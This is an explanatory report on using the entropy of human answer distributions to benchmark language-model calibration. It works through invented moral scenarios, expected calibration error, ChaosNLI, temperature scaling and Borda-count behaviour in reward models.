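# The entropy of human answers to decision scenarios as a benchmark for model calibration

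## Human answer distributions, entropy and calibration

People who read the same description of a choice often choose differently, and Shannon entropy measures how widely their answers spread. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so its answers have an entropy too. Researchers can use the human entropy as a benchmark, checking whether the model's entropy is high on questions that divide people and low on questions where they mostly agree.

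A decision scenario is a short description of a situation with a fixed list of actions or verdicts, from which the respondent picks one. Below are three invented scenarios, each with invented answers from 100 people.

In the wallet scenario, you find a wallet that holds $200 and the owner's address. Ninety-five people return it with the money and five keep the money. In the expenses scenario, a colleague you like has claimed a private $40 dinner as a work expense. Seventy people say nothing and 30 report it. In the diaries scenario, a friend who has died left a written request that you burn her diaries unread, but her daughter now asks you for them. Fifty-five people burn the diaries and 45 hand them over.

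### Response distributions

The response distribution of a scenario is the share of a stated population that picks each option. The shares are 0.95 and 0.05 for the wallet, 0.70 and 0.30 for the expenses, and 0.55 and 0.45 for the diaries. The population has to be stated because the shares change with it. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing how well language models predict the answers of groups, pairs each question with a description of the people who answered it, such as American workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. For some large surveys, it also includes separate distributions by age, gender, religion and other characteristics. One question can therefore have a dozen response distributions, each correct for its group.

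Observed shares are also only estimates. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each person's answer to an item is an independent draw from one fixed set of probabilities, and uses the observed shares to estimate those probabilities. With 100 answers, a share of 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the diaries result could easily come from a population that splits exactly in half. A later section covers estimating entropy from few answers; until then, this report treats the three splits as exact.

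### Entropy

The formula comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, a paper about reproducing at one point a message sent from another. For a scenario with $K$ options and shares $p_1, \dots, p_K$,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k .$$

The term $-\log_2 p_k$ measures how surprising an answer is. An answer that half the people give carries 1 bit of surprise, one that a quarter give carries 2 bits, and one that everybody gives carries none. Entropy is the average surprise over all the answers. In the wallet scenario, a person who returns the wallet contributes 0.074 bits and a person who keeps the cash contributes 4.322, so the average is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.286 bits. An option that nobody picks adds zero to the entropy.

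| Scenario | Options | Split | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet | return it / keep the cash | 95/5 | 0.286 |
| Expenses | say nothing / report it | 70/30 | 0.881 |
| Diaries | burn them / hand them over | 55/45 | 0.993 |

With two options, entropy runs from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 at an even split, and it rises more slowly as the split becomes more even. In a group of 100, the first five dissenters raise it from 0 to 0.286, while going from the expenses split to the diaries split moves 15 people and adds only about 0.11. Even a clear majority of 70/30 therefore has entropy close to the maximum. A contested scenario is one whose human answers have high entropy, so the expenses scenario is contested even though more than two thirds of the people agree.

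Entropy also does not show which option is most popular. If 95 people kept the cash and five returned the wallet, the result would still be 0.286 bits. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) illustrates this with label distributions whose probabilities are swapped without changing the entropy. A model could therefore match human entropy on every scenario while favoring a less popular option each time.

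### More than two options

The entropy of answers to a question with $K$ options is at most $\log_2 K$ bits, which occurs when people choose every option equally often. The maximum is 1 bit for two options, 1.585 bits for three, 2 bits for four, and 4.70 bits for 26, the most options of any question in SimBench. Suppose the expenses scenario also let people speak privately to the colleague or send the manager an anonymous note, and the answers split 40/30/20/10. The entropy would be 1.846 bits, nearly twice the figure for the diaries, and much of the difference would come from having more options.

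Normalised entropy removes this effect by dividing by the maximum:

$$H_{\text{norm}}(p) = \frac{H(p)}{\log_2 K} .$$

Normalised entropy runs from 0 to 1 whatever the number of options. The four-way expenses scenario scores 1.846 / 2 = 0.923, which puts it between the original expenses scenario and the diaries. For two options, the division leaves the entropy unchanged, since $\log_2 2 = 1$. Hu and colleagues use normalised entropy to measure human disagreement because their 20 datasets differ in format and need a common scale.

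Dividing by the maximum also removes the dependence on units. Many papers compute entropy with natural logarithms, which gives nats instead of bits, and some don't state the unit. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) uses entropy to track how much a model's answers to moral scenarios vary over repeated runs. It has three answer categories (two scenario-specific responses and one for refusals to take a clear stance) and gives the maximum as log(3), about 1.10. This is in nats and equals 1.585 bits. An entropy of 0.9 on such a scenario would be 82% of the maximum if the unit is nats and 57% if it is bits.

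A drawback of normalising is that the result depends on how many options are listed, including any that nobody picks. If the diaries scenario had a third option, such as burying the diaries with their author, and everyone still answered as before, the entropy would remain 0.993 bits but the normalised value would drop to 0.626. Whoever writes the list of options therefore has some influence over how contested the scenario looks.

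### A language model's probability over options

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An experimenter can therefore label a scenario's options A and B, end the prompt where the answer letter belongs, and look up the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". If these are 0.80 and 0.10, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, dividing both by 0.90 gives a distribution over the options of 0.89 and 0.11. This has the same form as a response distribution, so the same entropy formula applies.

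How to interpret these probabilities depends partly on how the model was trained. A base model is trained only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model, the kind people use in chatbots, is a base model trained further to follow instructions and be helpful. Hu and colleagues take the option probabilities directly from base models, but prompt instruction-tuned models to write out percentages. The choice of method can change the result considerably, and a later section covers it.

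### Accuracy calibration

In machine learning, "calibration" nearly always refers to being right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the version for classifiers: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Confidence here means the probability of the option that the model ranks highest. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted option, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

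$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

"Accuracy calibration" is the name for this property throughout what follows.

Nobody can check the equation directly, because a finite test rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence. The usual way round this is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Naeini and colleagues proposed in 2015. It sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy inside each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions:

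$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr| .$$

$B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number. Pavlovic works through a toy case in which a classifier labels nine pictures as cat, dog or toad. Its confidences are 0.51, 0.58, 0.63, 0.64, 0.70, 0.78, 0.83, 0.85 and 0.92, and it is wrong on the pictures with 0.51, 0.63 and 0.92. Five bins of equal width leave the lowest two empty:

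| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of about 0.104, where perfect calibration would give 0. Most of the error comes from one overconfident mistake, in which the classifier labeled a dog as a toad with 0.92 confidence. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Sorting the same nine predictions into ten bins raises it to 0.176.

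A model can have a low ECE and still be a poor classifier. Pavlovic describes a set of ten pictures with seven cats, two dogs and a toad. A classifier that answers "cat, 70%" every time has an ECE of zero, even though it can't tell the animals apart.

The accuracy calibration of language models depends heavily on the type of training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran more than 650 tests on maths and trivia questions with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated, including very small ones. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In one family of related models, the base version and a version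 trained to imitate example responses were fairly well calibrated, while a version further trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers was badly calibrated.

Their explanation starts from log loss, which base model training minimises. Log loss is the average surprise of the real text under the model's probabilities, where surprise is the negative log probability, as in the entropy formula. A model that is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them could lower its loss by reducing its confidence on that group, and long training on text should correct such an easily fixed error. Training that rewards preferred answers has no built-in correction of this kind.

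### Human calibration

Accuracy calibration needs a correct answer, and the diaries scenario may not have one. Baan and colleagues propose a different requirement for items on which people disagree. For each item $x$ and each option $c$, the model's probability $f_c(x)$ should equal the probability that a person picks that option:

$$f_c(x) = \Pr(Y = c \mid X = x) .$$

This is human calibration. A human-calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.95 to "return it" in the wallet scenario, 0.70 to "say nothing" in the expenses scenario and 0.55 to "burn them" in the diaries scenario. Its entropy therefore matches human entropy, but a model can match human entropy without being human-calibrated, as the example of the mostly dishonest wallet-finders showed. A later section defines two measures of how far a model is from matching humans, the entropy gap (EntCE) and total variation distance (TVD).

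The important words are "for each item". Accuracy calibration is a property of a whole set of predictions, so errors on different items can cancel out. Imagine a model that gives the first option 0.733 in all three scenarios, and score it against each of the 300 individual answers. It is right 220 times, which is 73.3%, so its ECE is zero. Yet it is 22 points too low on the wallet and 18 points too high on the diaries. Its entropy is 0.837 bits everywhere, so it is far too hesitant about the wallet and too sure about the diaries. (ECE runs into a further problem when the "correct" answer is a majority vote, which the next section takes up.)

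A model can also score badly on human calibration because it knows the right answer. Some SimBench questions are factual, and their response distributions include people's wrong answers. If 60 of 100 people pick the wrong capital of Australia, a model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.99 is very poorly calibrated to the human answers, but few users would object because it is accurate.

There is some reason to expect human calibration from base language models. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that expected log loss is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Suppose 70% of people answering the expenses scenario choose "say nothing". A model that gives this answer a probability of 0.70 has an average loss of 0.881 bits, which is the entropy of the answers and the lowest loss possible. If it predicts 0.90 instead, the loss rises to 1.103 bits. Training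 on a representative stream of such answers would therefore push a base model towards 0.70. Text from the internet isn't representative in this way, because people rarely write about returning a wallet but write a great deal about dilemmas, and the writers are not a sample of any population that a survey would recruit. The argument is a reason to measure human calibration in base models, but it is little help in predicting the result.

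*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) uses the similar phrase "entropy calibration" for an unrelated property of text generation, a match between the entropy of a model's generated text and its log loss on human text. It too uses the abbreviation EntCE, but its measure does not involve survey answers or disagreement between people.

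## Why the majority or average answer is a poor single ground truth

Researchers usually score a model against the majority answer, which is "return it" for the wallet, "say nothing" for the expenses and "burn them" for the diaries. The model gets a point whenever its top option matches, and the minority answers drop out of the data. Baan and colleagues showed that this makes accuracy calibration misleading wherever people disagree.

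### Scoring exact shares against a majority label

Their argument starts with an imaginary predictor that reports the exact distribution of human responses for every item. It is human-calibrated by definition, so a sensible measure of calibration should give it a perfect score. Its top option is always the one that most people chose, so its accuracy against the majority label is 1. But its confidence equals the share of people who chose that option, which is below 1 wherever anyone dissents. This gap between accuracy and confidence gives the predictor a positive ECE, which grows as people disagree more.

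With one scenario per bin, the running example gives:

| Scenario | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.017 |
| Expenses | 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.100 |
| Diaries | 0.55 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.150 |

The exact predictor's ECE is 0.267. A second model that gives every majority answer a probability of 1 has confidence 1 and accuracy 1, so its ECE is 0, even though its predictions imply that nobody would hand the diaries over, when in fact 45 people in 100 would. Changing the bins would not change either score, because when accuracy is 1 everywhere, ECE is 1 minus the average confidence. The exact predictor can therefore lower its ECE only by overstating how much people agree.

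Much of the trouble comes from the label. Suppose each of the 300 individual answers counts as a separate test, as in the example of the model that gave 0.733 to every first option. The exact predictor is then right 95, 70 and 55 times out of 100, exactly as often as its confidence implies. The table compares three predictors under both schemes and adds their average distance from the human shares. (With two options, total variation distance is just the difference in the share of either option.)

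| Predictor | ECE against majority labels | ECE against individual answers | Average distance from human shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the exact shares | 0.267 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain of every majority answer | 0 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| Gives every majority answer 0.733 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.144 |

Scoring against individual answers correctly reverses the ranking of the first two predictors. But neither version of ECE distinguishes the exact predictor from the one that always predicts 0.733, because ECE pools errors across scenarios.

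The certain model's perfect score can be defended if its probability means the chance that its pick is the majority answer, since its pick always is. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) distinguish this kind of reading from another. Some researchers read a model's probability as confidence that its prediction is right, and others read it as the share of people who would give that answer. An even spread over the options could therefore mean that people find all of them plausible, or that nobody should trust the prediction. Baan, Fernández and colleagues argue that both kinds of information are useful but that one distribution can't carry both. They would use the distribution for human answers and train a separate component to predict the model's errors.

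So ECE against majority labels is a valid test of whether a model's confidence matches how often its answer is the majority one, but not of probabilities meant to represent the share of people who choose each answer.

### The test on ChaosNLI

Baan and colleagues checked the argument on ChaosNLI, a dataset that Nie, Zhou and Bansal built to study disagreement (*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, 2020). In natural language inference, a person reads a short text and a statement, and says whether the statement is definitely correct given the text, definitely incorrect, or neither. People are judging meaning rather than deciding what to do, but each person picks one option from a fixed list, as in a decision scenario.

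ChaosNLI has 100 Mechanical Turk votes on each of 4,645 items. About 1,500 items come from each of three older datasets, SNLI, MNLI and αNLI (a variant in which people choose the likelier of two explanations). For SNLI and MNLI, Nie and colleagues deliberately chose items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed, so these parts contain far more disagreement than the datasets they come from. They tested workers on items where nearly everyone agrees, to keep out careless answers. For the SNLI and MNLI parts, about 40% of workers failed the entry test, and later checks blocked 14%.

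In one item, a woman is sitting on a bench with headphones on, and annotators judge the statement that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators marked it as definitely correct and two as neither, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neither". The majority answer changed on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. These rates are high because the items were selected for their 3–2 splits, and the changed items are only about 4% and 5% of the full development sets. Still, one would expect a small panel to fail on contested items. If five random people answered the running example, their majority would differ from the population's 0.1% of the time on the wallet, 16% on the expenses and 41% on the diaries.

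Even with 100 votes per item, the majority answer can change from one group of people to another. Nie and colleagues collected another 100 votes from a second group of workers on each of 200 SNLI items and 200 MNLI items. The two groups had the same majority answer on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. Their answer distributions were much alike, with an average Jensen–Shannon distance (a measure from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap) of 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI, compared with 0.22 and 0.31 for the best of nine classifiers. On a close item, a few votes can change the majority answer while hardly changing the shares, so the distribution is a more stable target than the majority label.

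Baan and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a text classifier from 2019, on SNLI and evaluated it on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. They also tried temperature scaling, the standard way to lower ECE. A classifier computes a raw score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number $T$ before the conversion. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them, without changing their order. At $T = 2$, for example, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 become 0.81 and 0.19.

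| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Exact predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Mean TVD from the human distribution | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The exact predictor outputs the observed shares of the 100 votes, so its accuracy and its distance of zero follow from its definition. Its ECE of 0.25 means that the largest share averaged about 75%. This is the worst ECE of the three, so RoBERTa looks better calibrated even though it chose the wrong majority on a quarter of the items. A variant of ECE that checks every option, not just the top one, gave the same order, with 0.16 for the exact predictor, 0.10 for RoBERTa and 0.05 for RoBERTa after scaling.

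Temperature scaling removed almost four fifths of RoBERTa's ECE but only about a sixth of its distance from the human answers, even though Baan and colleagues chose the temperature on the test items to give the method its best case. Scaling led to fewer very large errors, but also to fewer items on which the model matched the human answers almost exactly. On average, the model was less uncertain than people before scaling and more uncertain afterward.

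They also built two predictors from random samples of 20 of the 100 votes to see how good a realistic predictor could be. The two predictors' error distributions across items were nearly the same, with a TVD of 0.022. The TVD between RoBERTa's error distribution and that of a 20-vote predictor was 0.500 before scaling and 0.454 after.

Nie and colleagues' tests of nine classifiers show that accuracy at predicting the majority answer is a poor guide to how closely a model's probabilities match the human answers. DistilBERT, a compressed model, had the lowest accuracy on the SNLI and MNLI parts but also the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human answers, which is the extra surprise from using the model's probabilities in place of the human shares. On the MNLI part, an even split over the three options had a lower divergence than any of the classifiers. Accuracy fell from about 0.9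 on the items with the most agreement to about 0.5 on those with the least, so most of the remaining errors were failures to guess which option had a narrow lead.

These results come from old, small classifiers, and current language models may do much better or worse. The argument about ECE doesn't depend on these results, because it concerns a predictor that makes no errors. Researchers still use the dataset, and *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses its SNLI and MNLI parts in work on aligning language models with ambiguous labels.

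### Recalibration can move a model away from people

RoBERTa was overconfident enough that temperature scaling brought it slightly closer to people, but the same procedure can worsen a model that starts closer to them. The standard method chooses the $T$ that minimises log loss on the majority labels. The exact predictor's top option is always the majority answer, so its loss keeps falling as $T$ falls. At $T = 0.5$, its probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.55 become 0.997, 0.845 and 0.599, and as $T$ approaches zero they all approach 1, which would turn the exact predictor into the model that is certain of everything.

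Tao, Luo and colleagues produced this effect in a small experiment in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026). They generated three clusters of points, two with unanimous labels and one where annotators split 70/30, like the people in the expenses scenario. They trained a small neural network on the majority labels and then applied temperature scaling, which sharpened the predictions with a fitted temperature of 0.62. ECE against the majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but ECE against individual labels sampled from the annotators rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. Two other standard methods gave nearly the same results, and the remaining error was mostly in the 70/30 cluster.

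The remedy is to fit the correction to the full distribution of human answers. On a set of photographs with many labels per image, one classifier's temperature was 2.03 when fitted to majority labels and 3.18 when fitted to the full distributions. A higher temperature lowers confidence, so fitting to majority labels left the classifier too confident. Across four benchmarks, including ChaosNLI, the best method fitted to full distributions had 55–87% less error against sampled answers than ordinary temperature scaling. Two of the benchmarks were medical image sets with simulated annotators, so at most two tested the method against real people's answers.

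One randomly chosen answer per item worked as well as the full distribution for fitting the temperature. A single random answer gives little information about its item, but over thousands of items, random answers reflect the full distribution on average, unlike majority answers. A researcher with few votes per scenario can therefore avoid the worst of the distortion by keeping individual votes rather than combining them into a majority answer. Measuring how closely a model matches human answers on an individual scenario still requires many votes for that scenario.

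### Close votes and two-peaked scales

A majority label is also the same for a scenario where people split 51/49 as for one where they split 99/1, although the entropies are 0.9997 and 0.081 bits. A model that picks the less popular option loses one point in either case, even though 49% of people agree with it in the first scenario and only 1% in the second.

Numerical averages lose information in a different way. Suppose that, instead of choosing what to do, 100 people rate how wrong it would be to burn the diaries, from 1 (not wrong at all) to 7 (very wrong). If 50 answer 1 and 50 answer 7, the mean is 4, a rating nobody gave. A scenario that everyone rates 4 has the same mean. If the mean is the target, a model that answers 4 with full confidence matches both scenarios perfectly.

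The median is no more reliable on such a scale. If 55 people answer 1 and 45 answer 7, the median is 1. If six people then switch from 1 to 7, the median becomes 7, while the mean moves only from 3.70 to 4.06.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) simulate a case with the same structure in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Some options are worth a large amount to half of the users and nothing to the other half. For example, an option worth 1.8 to one half and 0 to the other has an average value of 0.9, which is wrong for every user. The paper's model, trained to output a distribution of values for each option, gave widely spread values for exactly these options.

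The response distribution is an average, since the share of people who burn the diaries is the mean of 100 answers coded as 1 for "burn" and 0 for "hand over". This averaging is harmless because it keeps a number for every option. Reducing the shares to one winner or one point on a scale discards that information.

### Cycles and Borda counts

Some datasets ask people to compare options two at a time, and here the majority may not even produce a winner. Take the expenses scenario with three options, and suppose that 100 people rank them as follows:

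| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | say nothing | speak privately | report |
| 33 | speak privately | report | say nothing |
| 32 | report | say nothing | speak privately |

A majority prefers saying nothing to speaking privately (67 to 33), speaking privately to reporting (68 to 32), and reporting to saying nothing (65 to 35). Each person has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, a possibility that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Whichever option the dataset records as correct, about two thirds of the people prefer one particular alternative. Counting only first choices would make "say nothing" the winner with 35 votes, though 65 people would rather report the colleague. The distribution of first choices (0.35, 0.33 and 0.32) has a normalised entropy of 0.999, which at least shows that there is no clear favourite.

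Pairwise comparisons matter for language models because developers train on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers pool these choices and fit a reward model, which gives each response one score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The usual fit assumes that response $a$ beats response $b$ with probability

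$$\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}},$$

where $u$ is the score. The formula has no place for who made the comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context, and they prove that the fitted scores rank the options by their Borda count, a voting rule. With $p(a,b)$ as the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$, and $p(a,a)$ set to one half, the Borda count over a set of options $\mathcal{A}$ is

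$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b) .$$

An option's Borda count is the average probability that it wins a comparison. In theory, a reward model trained without regularisation (an extra penalty on large scores) ranks options by this count. At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each option as it actually had. Predicted wins rise with the score, so an option with more actual wins must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and scores free to take any value. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so actual reward models may follow the Borda count only roughly.

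Borda counts can go against the majority. A case from their proofs fits the expenses scenario if the rankings are these:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | say nothing | speak privately | report |
| 30 | speak privately | report | say nothing |
| 10 | report | speak privately | say nothing |

Saying nothing beats both speaking privately and reporting by 60 to 40, and speaking privately beats reporting by 90 to 10. The Borda counts are 0.57 for saying nothing, 0.60 for speaking privately and 0.33 for reporting. The reward model would therefore score speaking privately highest, although a clear majority prefers saying nothing.

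This may be a reasonable compromise, since everyone ranks a private word first or second. But the result depends on which options are listed. Without "report", saying nothing would beat a private word 0.55 to 0.45, even though no one's view of those two options would have changed. A developer who pools comparisons has picked a voting rule with these properties, probably without meaning to.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled preferences rank options by their average value when people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every option, under mild conditions on that distribution. The pooled ranking can differ from the ranking by average value when a minority cares strongly about one option. In their example, a chatbot for college applicants has users mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income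 students pay for college. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which greatly harms the minority to spare the majority a small inconvenience.

Comparisons can't show this difference in strength. Suppose every user values an alternative response at 0, while half value the Pell Grant response at 3 and the other half at −1. The comparisons split 50/50, and the Pell Grant response has an average value of 1. If the values were 1 and −3 instead, the comparisons would still split 50/50, but the average would be −1. A response distribution has the same limitation, because it records that 45 people would hand the diaries over but not how strongly they feel about it.

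Siththaranjan and colleagues showed on a real dataset that the spread a single score discards can be useful. Half the comparisons were labeled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, so the disagreement was between two criteria. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful output. A standard reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of the prompts. A version that gave each response a distribution of scores, and ranked responses by the low end of that distribution, did so for 13.4%. This version was 66.2% accurate at judging helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. GPT-3.5 had relabeled half of the dataset, so this is weaker evidence about disagreement between people.

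### What entropy keeps and what it loses

With human entropy as the target, the certain model no longer scores well, because its entropy is always 0 while human entropy is above 0 on all three scenarios. The exact predictor matches human entropy in each scenario. This comparison does not require deciding which answer is correct, and unlike a majority label, it distinguishes a close vote from a nearly unanimous one.

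A majority label records only which option people favor, and entropy leaves this out. A predictor can swap the shares of the two options and still match human entropy, as in the example of the mostly dishonest wallet-finders. If it did this in all three scenarios, its accuracy against the majority would be 0. The majority answer is therefore still useful as a second check alongside entropy.

Baan and colleagues pair their entropy measure with a stricter check, the share of items on which the model ranks all the options in the same order as people do. RoBERTa matched the full human ranking on 62% of the items and the top option on 74%. Total variation distance (TVD) captures both order and spread in one figure, but it doesn't show which of them the model got wrong.

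On a rating scale, entropy also ignores how far apart the answers are. An even split between 3 and 4 has 1 bit of entropy, and so does an even split between 1 and 7, although the first is only a mild disagreement. Telling them apart requires a measure of distance along the scale, such as the standard deviation, which is 0.5 for the first split and 3 for the second.

### When a single answer is the right target

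Averaging became standard because it cancels random error. Suppose a question has a correct answer and each annotator finds it with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A majority of five is then right 94% of the time. The minority votes are mistakes, and a model that reproduced them would be less accurate.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, sort tasks by how much the answer depends on the person giving it. Counting how often the name Susan appears in a document has one answer, so disagreement means that somebody miscounted. Saying what an image shows is well defined but leaves some truly ambiguous cases. Identifying sexist language draws on people's own experience and beliefs, so disagreement is part of what the researcher wants to measure. The expenses and diaries scenarios are of this last kind. Kraus and Kroll add that even these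 tasks attract some careless answers, so keeping every vote is also a mistake. A later section describes a method for separating careless answers from real disagreement.

When a question has a correct answer independent of the votes, the vote shares can be tested as confidence levels. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) gives the condition that, among questions where 60% of annotators choose the leading option, that option should be correct 60% of the time. The ChaosNLI test has no such outside check because the votes define the correct answer, so the exact predictor counts as right every time.

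Researchers can also write instructions that leave less room for opinion. Baan and colleagues noted in 2024 that annotators for some datasets must apply a single prescribed view, so any remaining disagreement is error. Accuracy calibration suits such data, but the rules may stop matching what people think. Kraus and Kroll recount a study of television violence whose coding scheme produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama full of fights.

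Some of the gains that earlier studies found from keeping annotators' disagreement may have come from corrected majority labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, had about six people label each of a set of handwritten digits. The new majority differed from the original label on about 3% of the images, and models scored about 3 percentage points higher on the disputed images when tested against the new labels.

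A small image classifier still did better when trained on the shares, with unsure answers given less weight, than when trained on the new majorities. It matched the original labels of the disputed digits 73.7% of the time, compared with 69.8%. Pavlovic and colleagues found a larger benefit in calibration on difficult images. They measured this with Kullback–Leibler divergence because they consider ECE unsuitable where people's labels vary.

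Finally, some situations force a choice. A moderator has to remove a post or leave it up, and the friend has to do something with the diaries. But a rule for choosing can be applied after people's answers have been recorded. An ethics committee that acts only on a two-thirds majority would follow the majority answer on the expenses, which has 70%, but not on the diaries, which has 55%. The committee could not apply that rule to a dataset that recorded only the majority answers.

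## Choosing the scenarios, the respondents and the answer format

The share of people choosing each option, and therefore the entropy, can change with who answers, what the instructions ask, what the scenario says and which options are available. So keeping everyone's answers helps only if the researcher also records these details. For example, if everyone in one country chooses to burn the diaries and everyone in another chooses to hand them over, each country has an entropy of 0 bits, while an equal mix of the two has an entropy of 1 bit.

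The wording of the instructions can likewise affect the answers. In the expenses scenario, someone may believe that she ought to report her colleague but know that she would say nothing, so "What would you do?" and "What is the right thing to do?" could produce different splits.

### Mixing easy and contested scenarios

A human-calibrated model puts most of its probability on one answer where people agree and spreads it across answers where they split, so a test needs both kinds of scenario and some in between. Leaving out the scenarios where people agree also distorts the statistics. The table shows an invented model whose entropy differs from the human entropy by exactly 0.1 bits on each of eight two-option scenarios.

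| Human split | Human entropy | Model entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0.000 | 0.100 |
| 95/5 | 0.286 | 0.386 |
| 90/10 | 0.469 | 0.369 |
| 80/20 | 0.722 | 0.822 |
| 70/30 | 0.881 | 0.981 |
| 65/35 | 0.934 | 0.834 |
| 60/40 | 0.971 | 0.871 |
| 50/50 | 1.000 | 0.900 |

The entropy correlation (the correlation between human and model entropy) is 0.96 across all eight scenarios but −0.54 across the last four, although the errors are no larger there. The human entropies of those four differ by at most 0.12 bits, so errors of 0.1 bits are enough to change their order. Adding contested scenarios would make the correlation more stable, but their entropies would still lie in the same narrow range.

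The average entropy gap (model entropy minus human entropy) also changes, from 0 over all eight scenarios, where the errors cancel, to −0.05 over the last four. Human entropy in those four is already close to its maximum of 1, so a model's entropy can fall much further below it than it can rise above it. A set of only contested scenarios will therefore tend to make models look too certain.

Such a set also gives a misleadingly good score to a model that answers 50/50 whatever the scenario. Its entropy differs from human entropy by an average of about 0.05 bits on the last four scenarios, a smaller error than the invented model's, but by 0.34 bits on all eight.

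Scenarios with middling entropy are the hardest to write. An entropy of 0.5 corresponds to a split of 89/11, so about one respondent in nine has to choose the minority answer. A writer who aims for an obvious case or a real dilemma will seldom produce such a split, and a pilot survey is the practical way to find scenarios that do. The final measurement should use new respondents, because a small pilot will make some scenarios look more contested than they are. This happened with the first five votes on the ChaosNLI item about the woman with headphones.

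### Existing sets of scenarios

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, by Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, introduces MoralChoice, a set of 687 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios for surveying language models. Each scenario offers two actions, and the scenarios are based on ten moral rules such as "do not kill". GPT-4 drafted the low-ambiguity scenarios, and three annotators voted on whether one action was clearly better. The researchers wrote 100 high-ambiguity scenarios by hand, used an older OpenAI model to expand them to 2,000, and kept 680 after removing duplicates and incoherent cases. Annotators labeled the rules that each action breaks, but nobody asked people which action they would choose. MoralChoice therefore has no distributions of human answers, and "high-ambiguity" is the researchers' own judgment.

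A later survey suggests that this judgment is only roughly right. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, asked 132 people about 20 scenarios based on the high-ambiguity part. On 12 of them, between 30% and 70% of people chose the action that breaks a rule. On the other eight, more than 70% chose the same action, so the entropy was below 0.881. Only about 33 people answered each version of a scenario, so some of these majorities may be due to chance.

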